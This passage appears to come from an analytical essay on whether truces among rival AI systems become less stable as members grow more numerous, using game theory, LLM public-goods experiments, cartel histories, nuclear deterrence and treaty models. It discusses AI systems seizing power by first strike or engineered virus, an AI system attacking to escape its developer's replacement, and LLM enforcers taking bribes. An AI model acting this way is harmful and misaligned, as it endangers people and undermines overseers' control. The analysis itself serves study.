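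An earlier model, from *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015), seems to contradict this. It was inspired by a Chinese nature reserve where the authorities fine every household in a group if they detect one illegal activity. In the model, people copy strategies that earn more, and cooperation spreads most easily in small or large groups and least easily in groups of intermediate size.

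Large groups do well in that model because it also includes targeted punishment. After the authorities fine the group, each cooperator may fine each defector separately, so a lone defector faces more fines in a larger group. Without those extra fines, cooperation survives only if dp > c(1 − r/N), where d is the collective fine, p the chance of detection, c the cost of cooperating, r the factor that multiplies contributions and N the size of the group. With the values Chen and colleagues use in most of their examples (d = 1, p = 0.5, c = 1 and r = 3), this condition holds only in groups of up to five. The model also has no accidents, so a group of cooperators never pays a fine. The model therefore gives little support to collective punishment among large numbers of fallible agents.

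### Who does the punishing

Somebody has to impose a targeted penalty, and each member would prefer that another do it, as with stopping an attack. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* explains how this second-order free-rider problem can destroy cooperation: members who punish do worse than those who don't, so punishers die out, and then free-riders drive out the cooperators.

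Free-riding gets worse as the number of possible punishers grows, but in a simple model it soon levels off. Suppose that M agents could each punish a defector, that one of them is enough, and that an agent that punishes loses a fifth as much as it gains from seeing the defector punished. If the agents can't coordinate, each acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that nobody acts is then 0.2^(M/(M−1)), which is 4% with two possible punishers, 16% with nine and nearly 20% with 99.

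Differences in strength can determine who punishes a defector. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), people tacitly left punishment to the strongest member of the group, even when that member lost money by punishing. Under a truce, the strongest agent might also become the usual enforcer. But the strongest agent is also the hardest to punish, so this arrangement leaves the group unprotected if that agent breaks the truce.

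Members could instead agree to punish only when enough others will join in. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled this for groups of 18 people, with losses meant to resemble those in early human societies. Members willing to punish begin by sending a signal, which involves a large enough loss that bluffing isn't worthwhile. They then punish free-riders only if enough others have signalled too. Punishing together also reduces the total loss to the punishers. With the model's main values, four punishers together lose a quarter as much as one acting alone, so each loses a sixteenth as much.

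This arrangement limits free-riding because some punishers are indispensable. If punishment takes four members and exactly four are willing, it stops when any one of them drops out. In groups with more punishers than they need, a punisher gains by dropping out. The two effects balance when some members punish and others don't. Groups of 18 that required only four punishers got about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds could bring. Coordinated punishment could also spread from a rare start in groups of 72 if cooperation was somewhat more valuable relative to what cooperators gave up. A truce with many members might therefore need only a fairly small number of enforcers.

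The model assumes that a heavily outnumbered target can rarely hurt its punishers. This is reasonable for one forager facing four others, but an AI system with an engineered virus could hurt four enforcers as easily as one. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) makes a related objection in its title. Boyd and colleagues also assume that a tenth of people fail to cooperate in each period, even when they expect punishment. Their groups can tolerate almost two defections per period because each does little damage.

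Another solution is for members to pay for enforcement in advance, as people pay taxes for a police force, though some might refuse to pay. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, cite earlier research suggesting that such a fund supports stable cooperation only if it also punishes non-payers. They propose punishing non-payers first, so that the fund doesn't run out of money. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* reports that most players chose a common fund over individual punishment once non-payers could be punished. Defection fell, but so did the group's overall efficiency, because punishment used up resources. Rivals under a truce would also have to decide who commands the force they have paid for. A force strong enough to punish any of them would be close to the higher authority that a truce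 lacks.

### Sanctions among AI models

AI models don't punish the way people do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens, each of which either gave another agent 1 token or took 3 away.

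If everyone contributed fully, each agent earned 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. These are some of the results, with figures from an earlier human experiment for comparison:

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | almost none by the end |
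| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |

The models without special training in reasoning cooperated well, but they did it by rewarding one another. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone and earned the most of any model. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less. o1-mini's stated reasoning was, correctly, that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could sanction it. This suggests that a capable agent may respond to a credible penalty but ignore a norm that nobody enforces.

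But punishment didn't reliably raise the agents' net earnings either. The high-effort version of o3-mini used the most punishment relative to rewards and earned only 37 tokens per round, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. That figure comes from a single run, and these models are old. The game also gave the agents new labels in each round, so they couldn't keep track of a repeat offender.

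Small details of the setup can also strongly affect the results of such experiments. Bin Tareaf (2026) found in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that swapping the order in which two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a test in which punishment did work as a deterrent. Agents contributed more after an initial punishment and kept doing so without further punishment.

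The risk of retaliation can also deter some models from punishing. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running on the model Mixtral decided not to punish in the first round because it might begin a cycle of retaliation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview never cooperated in a game with punishment when they couldn't talk, and always did when they could. Talking had a similarly large effect on the students in Pittsburgh.

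A market gives agents more ways to respond to a cheat. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade for 200 rounds and gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. They compared eight sets of rules by how much the honest agents gained in total:

| Rules | Honest agents' total gain |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
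| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Agents can pay 1 unit to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

The table leaves out three systems, based on contracts, reputation scores and formal complaints, whose results all fell between those for talking and paid punishment. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for paid punishment to free-riding, with each agent hoping that others would pay. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had used the sanctions, the market should have done about as well as the one with talking alone. It did much worse, even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Perhaps the honest agents punished one another or became more reluctant to trade. Ng and Shen ran each system only once, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

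The two best systems don't require agents to sacrifice much to punish a defector. The mediator makes cheating impossible, and cutting ties targets the defector with little loss to the punisher. Rivals under a truce could cut ties by refusing to trade chips or electricity with a defector. Mediation would be harder to set up because it requires an institution that every side trusts to carry out a bargain.

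Appointing one agent as the enforcer avoids free-riding, but the other agents may bribe it. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents contributed to a common pool for 15 rounds. One agent was a leader that could fine the others, and in some versions the others could offer it private payments. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders imposed smaller fines on free-riders that offered them payments, even when the leaders' instructions put the group's earnings first.

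Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 seldom offered bribes, but their leaders set fines badly and wasted much of the gain from cooperation. Fines destroy tokens in this game. In the least productive version, each token contributed adds only half a token to the group's total wealth, so a fine of one token cancels the gain from contributing two.

Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines didn't reliably solve these problems. When one member always contributed nothing and offered the leader a minimal bribe, disclosure lowered the group's earnings. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that a public finding from their random audits leads to the agreed penalty. If the enforcer is corrupt, members can instead learn from the published findings that they can defect with little penalty.

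### What punishment cannot deter

Even an honest and well-funded enforcer can deter an agent from defecting only if the agent expects that it might lose, that the others will identify it, and that it will still have something they can take away. The first condition matters because an agent that wins outright doesn't face punishment.

The earlier calculation for N equally rich agents assumed that an attacker that fails loses everything. Suppose instead that the others identify a failed attacker with probability i and take all it has, while an unidentified one carries on as before. If the attack succeeds with probability s, it is worth sN + (1 − s)(1 − i), measured in equal shares of the total, and keeping the truce is worth 1. Punishment therefore deters the attack only if

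s ≤ i/(N − 1 + i)

| Chance of identifying a failed attacker | Highest chance of success that punishment deters, 2 agents | Same, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

An attacker is usually less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but if a single weapon works against all nine, having more rivals only increases what the attacker can win.

Patience doesn't appear in this formula. In the usual repeated game, a sufficiently patient agent gives up a one-time gain to protect its future. A conqueror keeps its gain forever, so caring more about the future makes both peace and victory more valuable. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on random audits has a similar limit, because it assumes that the gain from one defection stays bounded as the group grows. They mention price competition in a market that grows with the number of firms, where the gain isn't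 bounded because a firm that undercuts all its rivals wins more when there are more of them. When the gain grows like this, targeted punishment can fail even with good monitoring.

To target a penalty, the members must also identify the culprit. Inspectors might easily trace a missile or a seized data centre, but a pathogen could come from any of several laboratories. The members can use sabotage to stop an attack under way without knowing who ordered it. If they give up on finding the culprit and punish everyone, they return to the system that works worst in large groups.

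An agent may also have little left to lose. Suppose an AI system expects its developer to replace it soon, so the truce is worth only a fifth as much to it as before, and victory would save it from replacement. With two agents and certain identification, a 10% chance of winning is then enough to tempt it to attack, instead of 50%. Harsh penalties can create the same problem. Permanent expulsion deterred attacks well in the earlier comparison, but an expelled agent that still has its weapons has no further reason to hold back. Taking away some of an offender's computing power would work better, as long as it keeps enough for the next penalty to matter.

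The threat of punishment, like deterrence in general, also does little to prevent accidents and false alarms, though the prospect of a fine gives agents a reason to spend more on prevention.

If punishment removes a share d of each agent's hazard, the aggregate hazard is Nλ(1 − d). With λ at 1% a year and d at 60%, ten agents have an aggregate hazard of 4% a year, the same as four agents with no punishment. Two agents under the same system have an aggregate hazard of 0.8%, a fifth as much. To bring ten agents down to that level, punishment would have to remove 92% of each agent's hazard, which is impossible if more than 8% of that hazard comes from accidents, false alarms and winning first strikes.

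## What cartels, nuclear-armed states and treaties show about numbers

Firms that fix prices have to enforce their agreement themselves, because it is illegal and no court will uphold it. Each member of the cartel promises to keep its price high or its output low, but could earn more for a while by secretly undercutting the rest. Economists know when dozens of cartels began and ended, so they can estimate a hazard rate for them, which nobody can yet do for truces among AI systems.

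### How long cartels last

In theory, larger cartels should be more fragile. Suppose that n equal firms share the profit a monopolist would make. A firm that undercuts the others takes all of that profit for one period, and then competition drives everyone's profit to zero. The extra gain from defecting, g, is n − 1 times a firm's normal share, so the grim-trigger condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) becomes

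δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain a cartel, two firms need a discount factor of 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9, so larger groups need more patience. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) set out this reasoning in *What Determines Cartel Success?* before surveying the evidence. This doesn't always hold, since Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite standard market models in which larger groups need less patience.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, followed 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had 2 to 35 members, with an average of 7.4, and lasted an average of 8.1 years. The model separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that collapsed from within, including those in which a member confessed. Each extra member lowered the estimated hazard of collapse from within by 6%. The 95% range runs from a fall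 of about 17% to a rise of about 6%, so the true effect could easily be zero or a small rise.

Even the top of that range is hard to reconcile with H = Nλ. Under that formula, the hazard doubles when membership goes from five to ten, but at the top of the range the hazard would rise by only about a third.

Earlier studies also did not find that larger cartels end sooner. In one American sample from 1970, 52% of the 79 cartels with up to ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. Chance could easily produce a gap that large in samples this small.

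A trade association or a government usually helped to run recent international cartels that had more than about half a dozen members. Members of the European cartonboard cartel, for example, reported their orders, production and sales to a Swiss company called Fides, which sent back the totals. A large truce would need a similar shared inspectorate. Active trade associations cut the hazard of collapse from within by 78%, but they also made the authorities about 2.5 times as likely to break up the cartel. The estimate for extra members already allows for trade associations, so they can't fully explain why size seems not to matter.

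### Whether one cheat can end a cartel

Levenstein and Suslow could identify the main reason that 79 cartels ended. Cheating by a member was the main reason in only six, which is about one case for every 109 years that a cartel operated, or 0.9% a year. Growing competition from outsiders ended seven, and the authorities broke up 49 without a member volunteering to confess. In the other 17, a member applied for amnesty.

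One member's cheating can sometimes end a cartel. The aluminium phosphide cartel lasted only eleven months after one producer charged much less than the agreed price. But many cartels survived cheating for years. Members of the Sugar Institute, an American cartel, mostly ignored price cuts or matched them. When one maker of insulated pipes refused the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20%, yet the producers kept meeting.

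Confession is more dangerous, because one member can bring in the authorities and end the cartel for everyone. In 1993, the United States began offering automatic amnesty to the first member that came forward before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to two a month. The policy moved cartels closer to a weakest-link structure. The hazard of collapse from within was about four times as high after 1995, though tougher enforcement in general probably explains part of the increase.

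The hazard of collapse was also 3.4 times as high when at least one firm in a cartel earned too little to cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to care about future profits. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a member, which supports the view that more rivals bring more danger. However, only about 4% of the observations included such a firm, so the effect raised the average hazard by only about a tenth.

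Cartels rarely relied on the harsh punishments that are central to repeated-game theory. A third of them had a compensation plan instead. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy vitamins from firms that had sold less. Cartels with such plans had an 86% lower hazard of collapse, while those that retaliated against cheats had about four times the usual hazard. Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel in serious trouble is more likely to retaliate. But the parties to a truce could use compensation for small breaches, such as exceeding a limit on computer chips, and keep penalties for larger ones.

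### Laboratory markets with two to six firms

Real firms decide whether to join a cartel, but in a laboratory the researcher can set the size of the group. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had people play firms choosing how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rose. Pairs sometimes held back output to keep the price up. Groups of three produced about as much as selfish firms would in theory, and groups of four or five never colluded.

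Later work broadly agrees. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two of their own and found that collusion without an explicit agreement fell when a market went from two firms to three, and again from three to four. The difference may be less clear among professionals. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a 2014 experiment found no significant difference in collusion between two firms and three when the players were managers who couldn't communicate.

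Typed messages removed most of the effect of numbers. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran markets with 180 people, half of whom could chat before each decision. The table gives each market's total profit as a share of the most it could have earned:

| Firms | Selfish play, in theory | Actual profit without messages | Actual profit with messages |
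|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 92% | 99% |
| 4 | 64% | 63% | 97% |
| 6 | 49% | 40% | 94% |

In these markets, a firm that cheats takes only part of the others' profits. When firms compete on price instead, the cheapest wins every customer and the rest earn nothing. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) tested markets of this kind and found that talking raised profits whatever the number of firms. But Fonseca and colleagues report that cooperation in those markets broke down as the number of firms rose, even with messages. They suggest that one reason may be that a single cheat does more harm, which would fit predictions based on strategic uncertainty.

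The price-setting markets are the better guide to a truce that one defector can end. In the Pittsburgh experiment, messages restored cooperation among four players even though one defector could spoil it for all of them, so talking may work well in small groups and less well in large ones. The experiments may also explain why the laboratory results differ from the cartel records. Real cartels talk, and most can survive a cheat, and the number of participants seems to matter least when both conditions hold.

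### A cartel with 7,000 members

The roughly 7,000 members of Quebec's maple syrup cartel account for over 90% of Canadian production. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, the federation that runs the cartel monitors their sales, and a producer that breaks the rules can have its sugar shack searched and its syrup seized. The producer may then face fines and legal action, and can eventually lose the farm.

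These penalties work because the government approves of the cartel and the law backs it, so the federation has the higher authority that a truce lacks. No single member can do it much harm, either. The average producer makes about one seven-thousandth of the federation's syrup, and if a hundred average producers sold everything secretly, they would divert less than 1.5% of the supply. The federation is good evidence that rules can hold thousands of members together when a state enforces them and each member is weak, but it provides almost no evidence about whether ten powerful agents could hold together without a state.

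### Two great powers or several

Great powers have no authority above them, and political scientists have argued since 1964 about how many make for the most stable peace. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Kenneth Waltz favoured two. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew which rival to watch, and neither could rely on anyone else to resist the other. They were also so much stronger than their allies that an ally could change sides without upsetting the balance, whereas one such change among five roughly equal powers might upset it.

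Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the same year, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, that a system with more powers is more stable. With more powers, a state that opposes another on one issue may need its help on the next. Each state also has less attention for any one rival, so a state with four rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention on average. If a quarrel needs a certain share of a government's attention before it can grow into war, fewer quarrels will get that far.

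The formula for risk between pairs gives a way to test the argument about attention. Suppose the hazard for each pair falls in proportion to the attention that each state gives the other, so that μ = k/(N − 1), where k is the hazard when there are only two states. The aggregate hazard is then

H = μN(N − 1)/2 = kN/2

Even with divided attention, five powers have 2.5 times the hazard of two, because the number of pairs grows faster than attention falls. Deutsch and Singer's conclusion therefore depends on the minimum level of attention, or on something else that makes the risk within each pair fall more steeply. Divided attention also makes a government slower to notice a rival preparing an attack.

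Statistical tests haven't settled the question. *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972) compared the concentration of military and economic strength among the major powers with the amount of war between 1820 and 1965. Greater concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) found that major powers went to war most often at intermediate levels of concentration.

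Five states can be equally powerful or one of them can dominate, so the concentration of power isn't the same as the number of powers. The effect of the number itself is hard to measure because the Cold War is the only clear period in modern history with two superpowers. Nuclear weapons arrived at the same time, so no statistical method can isolate how much of the peace between the superpowers came from there being only two of them.

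A single great power could end the peace, as Germany did in 1939 by invading Poland. But it couldn't destroy all the others at once. They had years to mobilise, and eventually won and made a new settlement. An AI system with a sufficiently powerful first strike might leave its rivals unable to recover and fight back.

### Whether more nuclear-armed states are safer

Waltz went further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), arguing that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely. He thought that leaders could misjudge how much their country would suffer in a conventional war, but that none would underestimate the loss of several cities. In his view, even a small nuclear force deters an attack if the attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it.

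The political scientist Scott Sagan replied to Kenneth Waltz in a book they wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). He argued that military organisations, rather than perfectly rational governments, control nuclear weapons. Officers may favour a preventive war, leave their forces exposed to attack or follow routines that cause accidents.

Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an American base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

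Waltz and Sagan disagree mostly about λ. Waltz thinks that fear of retaliation brings the risk of deliberate attack close to zero, even for new nuclear states. Sagan thinks that accidents and misjudgements leave each state with a hazard that fear can't remove, and that these hazards add up as more states get nuclear weapons.

Waltz and Sagan could both be right, because nuclear weapons can prevent conventional wars and still cause a rare disaster. Suppose the weapons eliminate a 1% annual chance of conventional war between two neighbours. If a nuclear war would kill a hundred times as many people, the weapons save lives on average only if they add less than a 0.01% annual chance of nuclear war. India and Pakistan fought near Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan's supporters can point out that the weapons did not prevent this war, though Waltz's can reply that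 it stayed small.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can reveal

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the annual risk has been constant, those 81 years are consistent with any value from zero to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence (3 divided by 81). At 3.7% a year, there would be about a 50% chance of a nuclear war within 19 years.

That range is too wide to tell whether nuclear peace is safe or has just been lucky. The record tells us even less about how the hazard depends on the number of armed states. There were two to four such states between 1949 and China's first test in 1964, and those 15 years alone are consistent with a hazard of up to about 20% a year. There have been nine since North Korea's first test in 2006, and those 20 years alone are consistent with a hazard of up to about 15% a year. The hazard could therefore have risen or fallen by a large factor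 between the two periods.

Three different rules about numbers fit the record equally well:

| How the hazard depends on numbers | Highest rate that fits | Implied hazard with nine states |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3.7% in total | 3.7% |
| It grows with the number of states | 0.56% for each state | 5% |
| It grows with the number of pairs | 0.17% for each pair | 6% |

These figures are based on dates of 1967 for Israel's first weapons, 1974 for India's (the year of its test) and 1998 for Pakistan's, and they include South Africa for about ten years. Other dates would change them slightly. No war has occurred under any number of states, so the record gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

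Near misses are more common than wars, so they provide more cases to study, but most of the known ones involved the United States or the Soviet Union, which have had the most weapons for the longest time. The United States has also released far more of its records than most nuclear states, so a count of near misses by country would partly measure how open each government is.

Nuclear peace is the closest of these cases to a truce that one defector can end, because a single launch could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. But no attacker could expect to escape retaliation from a rival with missile submarines at sea, so the long peace provides no evidence about how rivals behave when one thinks it could strike first and win.

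### How many countries a treaty can hold

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental treaty if each was free to leave. When the gains from full cooperation were large, only a few would stay, often no more than three. Many would stay only when cooperation would achieve little.

A simple version of the model gives the number exactly. There are N identical countries, and each unit of pollution that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. A country that cuts x units pays x²/2. Acting alone, a country cuts 1 unit, since the next would cost it more than it gains. If k countries sign a treaty, each counts the benefit to all k members and cuts k units. A member's net benefit is then

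N − k + k²/2

If one member leaves, it cuts only 1 unit, while the remaining k − 1 members reduce their cuts to k − 1 units each. The country that left gets

(k − 1)² + N − k + 1/2

Staying in the treaty is at least as good as leaving when (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so k, the number of members, can't be more than 3, however many countries there are in the world. With a hundred countries, a treaty of three achieves about 0.1% of the gains of full cooperation.

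In this model, when one country leaves the treaty, the other two stay in it but cut somewhat less, and the country that left still gets most of the benefit. Large treaties fail because a country loses too little by leaving.

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reach a much more hopeful result by assuming that if some countries leave, the rest stop cooperating with one another. In the example, all hundred countries would stay under this assumption, because each gets 5,000 under full cooperation and only 99.5 without it. The assumption is weak because if one country left, the other 99 could still get about 4,900 each by continuing to cooperate, so they would be foolish to stop.

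If one defection would destroy a truce, its members don't need such a threat, because the truce will collapse whether or not the others want it to. Barrett's limit of three therefore doesn't apply. The members have more reason to stay than members of a pollution treaty do, as long as the collapse would hurt the defector too. An accident or the members' fear of one another could still break the truce.

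Treaties can also penalise countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in them with non-members, and every member of the United Nations has joined. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus calculated that modest tariffs on outsiders could sustain a large climate agreement that would otherwise collapse. This form of targeted punishment works because outsiders want to trade with members, so it might not deter an AI system able to supply its own chips and electricity.

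A clear danger threshold can also help. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, asked groups of ten people to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The groups usually succeeded when they knew the exact amount needed, and almost always failed when they knew only that it fell within a wide range. Rivals who agree to keep their computing power below a dangerous level may fail in the same way if nobody knows what that level is.

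Some large security treaties survive a defector because most members' security doesn't depend on that one country. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The other members, about 190 states, stayed in. The United Nations Security Council also imposed sanctions on North Korea, so the treaty had some enforcement.

### How selection can hide the effect of numbers

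Firms and governments choose whether to make an agreement and with whom, which can hide the effect of numbers. Suppose firms form a cartel only if they expect it to last at least eight years on average, so its aggregate hazard can't be more than 12.5% a year. If all members have the same λ, it can be up to 6.25% in a pair but only 1.25% in a group of ten. At these limits, cartels of both sizes last eight years on average, and a study comparing them would find no effect of numbers. Yet adding an eleventh member with the same λ to the group of ten would still raise its hazard by a tenth.

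Agreements that fail quickly are also less likely to leave a record. Levenstein and Suslow warn that very short-lived cartels may form and disappear without the authorities noticing. Suppose 90% of large cartels last three months on average and the other 10% last eight years. About 84% of the cartels that survived a year would then come from the longer-lasting group. An economist who saw only these survivors would conclude that large cartels are usually stable, even though 90% of those formed were short-lived. The problem is more extreme for nuclear war, because a sufficiently destructive war would leave nobody to study the record.

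Laboratory experiments avoid both problems because researchers assign people to groups and record every failure. The experiments therefore deserve some weight against the cartel data, even though the players are often students and the stakes are small.

Cartels also survived defections of a kind that might end a truce. Suppose each firm in an average cartel, which has 7.4 members, cheats once every ten years. Some firm would then cheat about every 16 months, but the cartel could still last eight years because the others can match a price cut, demand compensation or ignore it. If every defection were fatal, as the release of an engineered virus could be, the same group cheating at the same rate would last 16 months on average.
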